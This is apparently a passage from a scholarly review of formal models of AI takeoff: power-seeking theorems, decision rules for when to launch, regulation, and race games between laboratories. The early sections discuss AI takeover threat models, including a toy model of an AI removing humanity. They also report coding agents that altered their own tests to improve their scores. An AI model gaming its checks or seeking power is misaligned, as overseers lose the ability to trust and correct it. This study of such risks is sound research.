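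This objection applies directly to an attempt to extend the theorems to trained agents. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider every reward function under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. They assume, for simplicity, that training picks one of these at random with equal probability, and argue that the power-seeking results then help to predict what the agent would do in new situations. Considering only the reward functions that fit the training data is an improvement on counting all of them, but giving them equal probability brings back the assumption that fails for addition.

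Turner limited his conclusion to networks trained on text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback, and he excluded systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. When a reader asked about long training on the results of complex tasks, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea and might well produce broad agency. This exception matters more now that developers build agents to carry out long projects. The Marklund paper cites recent reports of coding agents that changed the tests of their own work to improve their scores.

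Small experiments provide plenty of evidence that systems learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when there were more than it needed. He replies that such examples rely on very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the objection, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do while carrying out a long task.

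It is also unclear whether an AI's objective would stay fixed. Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires suggests that it often would, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality, the choice of effective means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A standard control model cannot help decide between these views because it assumes a fixed objective. Isachenkov's conclusion could also fail if the objective changed, because after a century the AI might stop valuing whatever humans contributed.

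Marklund and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own work. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective, though it might behave as if it did. The paper leaves the question of when such a system would be safe to future research.

Even a system that came close to maximizing the right function might not take the optimal action. In the removal example with a removal cost of 9, the best plan is to remove humanity after 78 years, which gives a total payoff of 4.44, while never removing humanity gives 4.29. An AI trained to within 4 percent of the optimum could follow either plan, so an optimality result would not be enough to predict whether people survived.

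## Comparison with decision-theoretic models

Decision theory, the general study of choice under uncertainty, can describe a launch decision without any equations of motion. The decision-maker lists the available actions, the possible worlds, the probability of each world, and the utility of each action in each world. According to expected-utility theory, the best action is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification in the 1940s. They proved that people choose as if they were maximizing expected utility if their preferences among gambles meet four conditions: they can compare any two gambles, their rankings never form a circle, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome never reverses their ranking.

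Optimal control applies expected-utility theory to decisions made over time. The action is a policy, the outcome is a history, and the utility is the model's objective. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation splits the choice of a policy into many smaller choices, each a gamble over the value of the next state. Control models therefore assume the four conditions of expected-utility theory. Most also assume that total utility is a discounted sum, so the value of one year doesn't depend on what happens in other years.

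Equations of motion let a planner ask when to act as well as whether to act. In Bostrom's model, adding an equation for how the risk falls over time lowers the risk threshold for an immediate launch from 97 to 18.6 percent. The equations also represent quantities that accumulate, such as safety knowledge, and let later actions depend on what has happened in the meantime.

A control model requires more assumptions than a decision table. With a decision table, someone can simply enter their judgment that a two-year delay would cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent. A control model has to derive that figure from a rate of progress, and the same rate also determines the risk after ten years and after fifty, which the person may have had no opinion about.

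In the launch models with a known risk, a schedule fixed in advance does as well as a policy, because the planner foresees everything that happens. A policy can do better when the planner is able to learn something along the way.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose a launch carries a catastrophe risk of either 5 or 50 percent, and the planner considers the two equally likely. A successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and never launching 0.6. The planner can run a perfect test that reveals the true risk, but the delay multiplies all later payoffs by 0.9. After the test, the planner launches if the risk is 5 percent, for a payoff of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and otherwise never launches, for a payoff of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

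Regret is the difference between what an action yields in a given world and what the best action for that world would have yielded.

| Action | Payoff if risk is 5% | Payoff if risk is 50% | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Regret at 5% | Regret at 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.95 | 0.50 | **0.725** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never launch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
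| Test first | 0.855 | 0.54 | 0.6975 | 0.54 | 0.095 | 0.06 | **0.095** |

Three planners who agree on every payoff in the table choose different actions because they follow different decision rules. The one who maximizes expected utility launches now. The one who follows the worst-case rule, judging each action only by its lowest payoff, never launches. The one who follows minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, tests first because that minimizes the largest regret.

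Testing has a lower expected utility than launching now because of the delay. A test that caused no delay would raise the average payoff by 0.05, to 0.775, but the delay reduces it by 0.0775. The planner would test if the delay reduced later payoffs by less than about 6.5 percent. A planner who ran the test and launched regardless of the result would get only 0.6525, so testing is useful only if the result can change the decision.

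The probabilities affect only the first planner's decision. Launching now has the highest expected utility if the probability of low risk is above about 30 percent. Testing is best between 19 and 30 percent, and never launching is best below 19 percent.

### A launch policy that depends on test results

Bostrom extends his four-stage model with a more realistic version of the testing problem. When the finished system first exists, its risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely, and the planner doesn't know which. Safety work then lowers the risk as before. Each time it has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk therefore passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so the tests are poor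 at telling those two apart. They are better at exposing a very dangerous system.

The state now includes the planner's beliefs, a probability for each of the seven starting risks, which are updated by Bayes' rule after every test. Bostrom computes the best policy by working backwards through time in steps of 0.05 years. The policy specifies whether to launch or wait for each combination of date and beliefs. This kind of problem is called a partially observed Markov decision process.

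A simplified calculation shows how much test results can affect the launch date. With the four stages set out earlier, the first two tests come after about two and seven months. The average risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work alone brings it to 32 percent by the second test. If the system passes both tests, which happens about half the time, the planner's estimate of the risk is 13 percent. If it fails both, the estimate is 56 percent. If we ignore curvature and all later tests, the planner launches after 13 months in the first case and waits more than five years in the second. Without any tests, the planner would launch after about 16 months.

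In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy leads to a short expected delay, and to a launch within a year or two if the system was fairly safe to begin with. He compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a planner who has the same initial beliefs but no tests. Testing raises expected utility, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The percentage gains look small, partly, he says, because the assumed tests are rare and insensitive. He adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

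### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In Bostrom's model, the planner learns before the launch. Economists have studied the related problem of how fast a society should adopt a technology while still discovering its harms. The best speed depends on where knowledge of those harms comes from.

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, it comes from the passage of time. A planner decides, sector by sector, when the economy should switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. With probability μ the technology has harmful uses that will surface at some point, at a rate λ. As long as nothing bad happens, the planner becomes more confident:

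dμ/dt = −λ μ (1 − μ)

If the disaster comes, a sector that has already switched is unable to switch back with probability η. Write N and O for a sector's output with the new and the old technology, D for the damage per unit of new output, ρ for the discount rate, and g_N and g_O for the growth rates. In the case where damage is at least as large as output, the planner switches a sector when

N − O > μ λ η [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) N/(ρ − g_N) ]

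The left side is the extra output now, and the right side is the chance per year of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the discounted loss from being trapped permanently.

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The dates below follow from the condition above.

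| Adoption | New technology grows 2.6% a year | 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | year 18 | year 9 |
| Half have switched | year 35 | year 48 |
| All have switched | year 43 | year 59 |

Faster growth speeds up the first adoptions but delays full adoption by 16 years, because the term ρ − g_N falls from 1.4 to 0.2 percent. This raises the present value of a permanent loss that grows with the technology from 71 to 500 times the first year's loss, while the loss from waiting a few more years is relatively small. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth instead makes faster adoption optimal.

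In the slower case, the planner's estimate of the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent over 18 years, even though nobody uses the technology in that time. This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the disaster would be just as likely to reveal itself without any users. They make this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. They also point out that early adoption might either add to the risk or help people learn about it.

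Gans (2024) explores the second possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from Gan.) His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If society adopts a share x in the first period, it discovers an existing harm with probability x, so it learns nothing about a technology that nobody uses.

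Suppose first that society can undo its adoption. It should then adopt fully in the first period if the probability of harm is at most

(1 + w) b / (d + w b)

where w is the weight of the second period. (The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs require a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and w = 0.9, this is 39 percent. Without learning it would be b/d, or 25 percent. Society accepts an expected loss at first because it can stop if the harm appears and continue if it does not.

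The next table uses these numbers to compare Gans's assumption with "lab learning", his term for how learning happens in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In this example, the laboratory has a 50 percent chance of discovering an existing harm in the first period, whatever the level of adoption.

| Best adoption in the first period | Probability of harm 20% | Probability of harm 28% |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | none |
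| Learning by using, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning by using, irreversible | 69% | 42% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | none |
| Lab learning, irreversible | none | none |

At a 28 percent probability of harm, the best plan ranges from no adoption to full adoption, depending on how people learn and whether they can reverse adoption. Both are questions of fact rather than preference, and a modeler could in principle investigate them. Gans mainly considers harms that governments can react to, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for early adoption does not apply to a launch that might kill everyone, since there would be no second period in which to use what was learned. It could still support wide use of weaker systems if their failures resemble those of stronger ones.

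### Guarantees when the laboratory knows more than the regulator

All these models assume that the planner knows as much as anyone, but a real regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that a tax equal to the expected social harm fails in this situation, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. The paper's solution resembles the "test first" option. The regulator chooses between releasing the system immediately and first testing it in a restricted environment. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

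*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) goes further and assumes that the regulator doesn't know how the laboratory learns. The laboratory develops a technology step by step, can't reverse any step, and finds out privately whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. It may learn quickly, slowly or not at all. The regulator looks for the rule with the best guaranteed payoff across all these possibilities, without assigning probabilities to them. Under that rule, the laboratory pays a fixed fee to take part and no further tax on development up to a quota, beyond which development is banned.

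The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose one more step brings the laboratory a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 1 if it is harmful, while society gains 1 or loses 2. If the technology has a 60 percent chance of being beneficial, the laboratory expects to gain 0.2 by continuing and society expects to lose 0.2. Under a constant tax per step, the laboratory might stay just optimistic enough to keep taking steps, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society's losses can then grow without limit.

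Below the quota, whenever bad news makes the laboratory want to stop, society wants it to stop too, because the laboratory is always keener to continue than society is. A tax on each step could only distort that decision. If the laboratory continues to the quota whatever it learns, society's average payoff equals what it expected at the start, because learning changes the laboratory's beliefs but not how often technologies are harmful. Stopping early can only raise this payoff. The worst case is therefore a laboratory that learns nothing, so the regulator can calculate the guaranteed payoff without knowing how the laboratory learns.

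In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the laboratory and the public learn both from scaling up the technology and from waiting. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled the technology itself and had only public information. That path becomes a cap, which changes as public information arrives, and the laboratory may go slower. The cap gives the best available guarantee across every way in which the laboratory might learn more than the public, and across a broad class of laboratory preferences, in which the laboratory feels the harms less than society does or captures more of the gains.

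A planner who maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and discounts at a constant rate never wants to abandon the original plan. A worst-case planner may want to, because some possibilities drop out as time passes and a rule that made sense as protection against them may later look foolish. A laboratory that expects the regulator to change the rule can also influence the change through its own behavior. Regulators often address this problem by committing themselves in advance, for example through a law that is hard to amend.

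Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit doesn't need such a commitment. At any later point, whatever the laboratory has done, the regulator could not replace the rest of the rule with one that does at least as well against every possible laboratory and better against some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that has this property and gives the best guarantee. Rules that add taxes or rebates below the cap can match its guarantee at the outset, but the regulator would later see a way to improve them. The result assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it doesn't cover changes brought about by lobbying or a new government.

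### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a regulator who must divide a laboratory's computing power before knowing how safety research works. It uses the takeoff model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, with the same 75 percent risk at full speed. The regulator considers 13 descriptions of safety research and picks constant shares for capability research, safety research and customers. In all 13 cases, the shares must keep each capability milestone within 12 months of its full-speed date and keep customers' losses within a budget, here 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during a full-speed takeoff.

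If the laboratory can switch all its spare computing power to customers once the takeoff ends, the best rule allocates 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. Regret is how many percentage points higher the probability of catastrophe is under this rule than under the best constant shares for someone who knew the true description. The last column, derived from Gan's published figures, converts the same differences into cumulative hazard.

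| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk under the rule | Regret in points | Regret in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 93.54% | 88.38% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Also speeds up capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 | 0.12 |
| Also speeds up capability, and grows with computing power | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 | 0.09 |
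| Weak, fades, and also speeds up capability | 98.64% | 98.06% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Baseline, but danger continues after the takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The regret is zero in many rows because the customers' budget leaves the regulator few options. Unless safety work also advances capability, the budget allows the same shares however productive the research is, and their ranking hardly changes. If safety work does advance capability, customers get better models sooner, and an informed regulator would spend the savings on more safety research. Knowing whether safety work advances capability would cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

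Regret can be small even when catastrophe is almost certain. In the last row, the regulator could not have done better, yet the probability of catastrophe is still 99.25 percent. Gan acknowledges this and also warns that regret measured in probability shrinks when the probability of catastrophe is close to 1, so a different scale could lead to a different ranking of rules. The last two columns support this, since the case with the largest regret in percentage points (5.90) has a smaller regret in hazard than the case with 0.24 points.

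The chosen rule also depends on what happens after the takeoff. If the laboratory cannot use its spare computing power to serve customers, the best rule cuts capability research to 41 percent and the worst regret is 4.86 points.

### Who decides what is possible

Worst-case and regret rules appeal to people who distrust invented probabilities. But both rules need a list of possible worlds, and in the constructed example the decision depends on which worlds are listed. The worst-case planner refuses to launch because the list includes a 50 percent risk, and would refuse even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the risk was that high. If the highest risk on the list were 39 percent, the same planner would launch at once. The minimax-regret choice changes from testing to launching if the higher risk is 49 percent instead of 50.

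Adding a possible outcome doesn't always make the worst-case planner more cautious about launching. Suppose never launching could also turn out badly, perhaps because of a war that superintelligence would have prevented, so that its worst payoff is only 0.4. The worst payoff is 0.45 for testing first and 0.5 for launching now, so the planner launches now.

The minimax-regret choice can also depend on options that the planner would reject. Suppose the planner could use a faster rollout worth 0.96 if the risk is low and 0.3 if it is high. The planner rejects it because its largest regret is 0.3. But having the option raises the best attainable payoff in the low-risk world from 0.95 to 0.96, which increases the largest regret from testing to 0.105. The planner therefore switches from testing to launching now, which still has a largest regret of 0.1.

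Imperfect evidence is of little use to a planner who prepares for the worst case. In Bostrom's testing model, no number of passed tests rules out the possibility that the system started with a 99 percent risk. A planner who guarded against that possibility would ignore the tests and, in the scenario where the system exists today, pause for 6.3 years, the best length for a very dangerous system. A planner who maximizes expected utility uses every test result, because this approach assigns probabilities to the seven possible starting risks. Bostrom chose those probabilities for lack of anything better.

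Koh and Sanguanmoo did not have to choose which ways a laboratory could learn, because they include every way consistent with what the regulator already believes. The height of the speed limit still depends on the regulator's own probabilities and values, which enter through an ordinary expected-utility calculation. If full use of the technology would bring society a gain of 1 or a loss of 2, and the public will learn nothing more, a regulator who thinks it 75 percent likely to be beneficial sets no effective limit, while one who thinks it 60 percent likely bans it. The same theorem is consistent with both policies, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the decision about where to set the limits to democratic deliberation.

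Gan picked the 13 cases by hand, as is usual. They vary how safety research works but hold fixed the underlying danger at each level of capability, the value of customer services and the diminishing returns to safety work. The advantage of Gan's earlier productivity bound is that regulators can use it to identify which possibility they would have to rule out before making a promise.

In the constructed example, a planner who uses expected utility has to judge only whether the chance of a low risk is above 30 percent, while one who uses the worst-case rule has to judge whether a risk above 40 percent is possible at all. For a technology that nobody has built, almost any risk is possible, so the worst-case rule gives a definite answer only after someone decides which possibilities to ignore.

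## Comparison with game-theoretic models

The planners and regulators in the earlier models set the pace for everyone, or at least write the rules. In reality, several companies and governments choose their own pace, and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theory studies such situations. Its standard prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Every player can be worse off in an equilibrium than under the plan a single decision-maker would have chosen for all of them.

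### Two laboratories and a year's wait

Suppose each of two laboratories has built a system it could launch now or in a year. Launching now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety research would cut the risk to 10 percent. The first laboratory to launch wins, and if they launch at the same time, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains 100 if the launch is safe, and both laboratories lose 100 if there is a catastrophe.

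If both wait, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 35, 35 | −20, 60 |
| A launches | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

A planner who adds up the two payoffs would have both laboratories wait, for a total of 70 instead of 40. But each laboratory does better by launching, whatever the other does. It gets 60 instead of 35 if the other waits, and 20 instead of −20 if the other launches, so both launch. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a correct proof that waiting is optimal for the pair would not change either laboratory's choice.

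If a catastrophe costs each laboratory 500, the game is different.

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | −5, −5 | −100, −20 |
| A launches | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

Each laboratory now does best by doing what its rival does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both launch. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. Compared with launching, waiting gains a laboratory 15 if its rival also waits and loses it 40 if its rival launches, so it waits only if it is at least 73 percent sure that its rival will. Both laboratories would rather abandon the project, but the example doesn't allow that.

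Once the cost of catastrophe exceeds 350, a laboratory does better to wait if its rival waits. Launching alone would add 35 to its expected winnings, but it would also add 10 percentage points to the risk, for an expected loss of more than 35. If the rival launches, the cost of catastrophe doesn't affect the laboratory's choice, because the risk is 20 percent either way.

It is unclear which of the two games real companies are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Taken literally, that answer fits the second game, in which assurance that the others will pause is enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that a joint pause would be better but said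 that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. That concern matters in the first game, where a pause requires enforcement.

### Schedules, responses and promises

A *differential game* is an optimal-control problem with more than one decision-maker. With two players, the state changes at a rate g(t, x, u1, u2) that depends on both controls, and each player maximizes a separate objective. Player 1's value function satisfies

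−∂V1/∂t = max over u1 of [ f1(t, x, u1, u2) + (∂V1/∂x) g(t, x, u1, u2) ]

and player 2's satisfies an equation of the same form. Each equation contains the other player's control, so a modeler has to solve them together. The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs set out the theory in a book in 1965.

An *open-loop* strategy in such a game is a schedule fixed in advance. A *Markov* strategy is a policy, which responds to the current state. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each player's policy is the best reply to the other's from every state, including states that neither expects to reach. Open-loop and Markov strategies can lead to different outcomes in a game even without uncertainty, because a player can influence a rival that responds to the state but not one that follows a schedule.

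For instance, suppose that in the second game A chooses first and B sees the choice. B would copy A, so A would get −5 by waiting and −60 by launching. A therefore waits, and the bad equilibrium disappears. In the first game, B would launch whatever A did, so letting B see A's choice doesn't change the outcome.

A plan is *time-consistent* if the player who made it still wants to carry out the rest of it later. But players in a game often make a promise in order to change someone else's behavior, and once the behavior has changed, they no longer have a reason to keep the promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analyzed this problem for economic policy in 1977, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids it for a regulator.

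In the first game, each laboratory might promise to give the other 40 percent of its winnings. Launching alone would then be worth 0.8 × 60 − 20 = 28, less than the 35 from waiting together, so waiting would become an equilibrium. But after a safe launch, the winner gains nothing by keeping the promise. If both laboratories foresee that, the promise has no effect unless a court or a treaty can enforce it.

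### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory on the fact that the cost of catastrophe drops out when the rival is going to launch anyway. (The 2025 version had the title *The Suicide Region*.) The two players stand for countries such as the United States and China. Both know the value V of the prize and the probability π that a launch would be safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The first to launch pays I. If the launch is safe, the other player gets a share S of the prize, and if it is not, the catastrophe costs each of them D. The payoffs are

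leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Each player therefore wants to launch first as soon as V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose π is 90 percent, I is 9, D is 90 and S is zero. The race ends in a launch when V reaches 10. At that point the leader expects to lose 9, and a launch doesn't break even until V reaches 20. The range from 10 to 20 is Tan's "suicide region", where players launch at an expected loss because following would be worse. A planner who counts both players' losses waits until V is 30. If D is ten times as large, the planner waits until V is 210, but the players still launch at 10.

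Tan proposes either making whoever launches an unsafe system liable for an extra 2D or giving the follower part of the prize, a third in this example. Either remedy would move the launch to the planner's threshold of 30. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller liabilities would still delay a launch and that full liability could work for disasters people survive.

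The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. In Tan's equations, the rival launches at that same moment and at the same risk, as in the right-hand column of the tables for the two laboratories. The equations omit the left-hand column, where the rival also waits, the risk falls, and a large cost does deter. Tan notes that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The results differ because the players in that model decide whether to race, while Tan's are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. Tan's result that no catastrophe is large enough to restrain the players therefore holds for players who have already concluded that restraint is hopeless.

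Beliefs matter a great deal in this model too. If a player thinks its own launch has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance, launching first seems to prevent an expected loss of 9. That equals the cost I, so the player would launch however little the prize was worth. Both players can believe that their own launch would be safer by this margin, though at most one of them can be right.

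### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race among n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so a team can improve its chance of winning by reducing safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

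If no team knows any capability, including its own, the equilibrium takes two lines to derive. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. It also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. These balance when

s = μ/(e n)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e. That is just low enough to make it pointless for the runner-up to undercut it.

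The table gives the probability of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Case | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team without this information has little reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the race, while a team that knows it is weak, or only slightly ahead, has a strong reason to make the cut. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, adding teams makes it more likely that a very capable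 team wins, and such a team has no need to reduce safety.

In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down, so a planner in charge of all the teams would choose full safety and never have a disaster. The model's assumptions therefore guarantee that all of the risk in the table comes from competition. The teams also choose their safety levels once and can't react to one another.

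Information looks much more useful when competitors can react. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop, and they cannot restart. Each sees immediately when the other stops. Only advancing creates danger, so the hazard is a step hazard, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as its profits' growth rate exceeds the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the technology ends up between two bounds. The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper bound is the level at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop at the same level.

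The bounds can be far apart. Suppose two firms divide a fixed revenue, each year of lead multiplies a firm's revenue relative to its rival's by 1.22, and the hazard of disaster is 1 percent a year after one year of development, 2 percent after two, and so on. The race then lasts between 5.2 and 10 years, and the probability of disaster is between 13 and 39 percent. The firms would do best collectively if they stopped on the first day, since their total revenue never grows.

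The race can't last longer than ten years. After that, a firm wants to stop once its rival has, so either firm can end the race by stopping. This result depends on firms learning of each other's decisions quickly and reliably. If they learn slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same thing happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it also means that a firm loses less by letting its rival stop first, and for some levels of trust this destroys an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

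A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to slow down, pause and resume. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, and λ when it is above. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Strategies are Markov, so firms respond only to their two capabilities and the threshold.

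A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability a year than one that keeps pace with the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping pace, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), with β subtracted because each firm's progress also reduces the other's profits. If one firm keeps pace while the other races, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. These two quantities are the cutoffs in the main theorem when λ is constant.

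| Hazard above the safety threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; the firms cannot sustain lasting restraint |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety; racing is not an equilibrium |

If α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, the discount rate is 30 percent and the safety threshold advances half as fast as a racing firm, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year. These values have the same proportions as those in the paper's illustration. Between these cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both kept pace with safety, but neither gains by slowing down alone, as in the game where a catastrophe means a loss of 500.

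Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier in this model, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. The results differ because a leader in this model can hold back, let its rival catch up and then advance with it at a safe speed, while Tan's players can only lead or follow.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each firm can hide a new model for a fixed time before deploying it, and both race once they discover a breach. With the same numbers and a hazard of 9 percent a year, restraint holds if the hidden period is no longer than 6.1 years. With a hazard of 6 percent, the limit is 10.5 months. Whether regulators need to see inside laboratories therefore depends heavily on a hazard rate that nobody has measured. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do.

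### How much faster competition makes development

Those models show when firms race, but the technologies in them are invented. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors to the calibrated takeoff model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which had one laboratory and one regulator. Three laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. One laboratory wins a commercial prize worth half of the total stake, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

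Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard falls when all three laboratories take a month longer. If only one does, the hazard falls by V/3. The month costs that laboratory 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later, and about 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls. A racing laboratory therefore accepts the month only if

V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, that is, V ≥ 8.25%

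An industry that acts together counts all of V and does not risk losing the prize, since one of its members will win it anyway. It accepts the month if V is at least 0.25 percent.

| Who decides, and how | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
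| They race, but the prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent, which makes the prize look like the main cause of the race. But if the laboratories already count all the hazard they create, removing the prize closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The effects of the prize and the uncounted hazard multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them, and Gan reports both figures and their average.

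Gan assumes that racing laboratories give half of their computing power to capability research, so the 18-month takeoff is not a prediction. Gan then works out how much a head start must matter for that share to be an equilibrium. If a head start mattered half as much, the laboratories would give only 8 percent of their computing power to capability research, the takeoff would last 29 months and the risk would be 49 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no prize contest of this form would make the laboratories choose the 50 percent share.

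Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. If audits led every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the laboratories would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent in response. The risk would fall to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety effort under a common rule.

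A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. If one laboratory alone cut its research to the coordinated share, the others would slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall by 18 points to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve, though it is not trivial for one company's decision.

However, the laboratories in this game fix their shares for the whole takeoff, so none of them can punish a breach or reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms able to respond can sometimes sustain a safe pace without a regulator, and Gan acknowledges that such strategies could change the results. The conclusion that pledges do not hold is therefore well supported for laboratories that can't observe each other, but much weaker for those that can.

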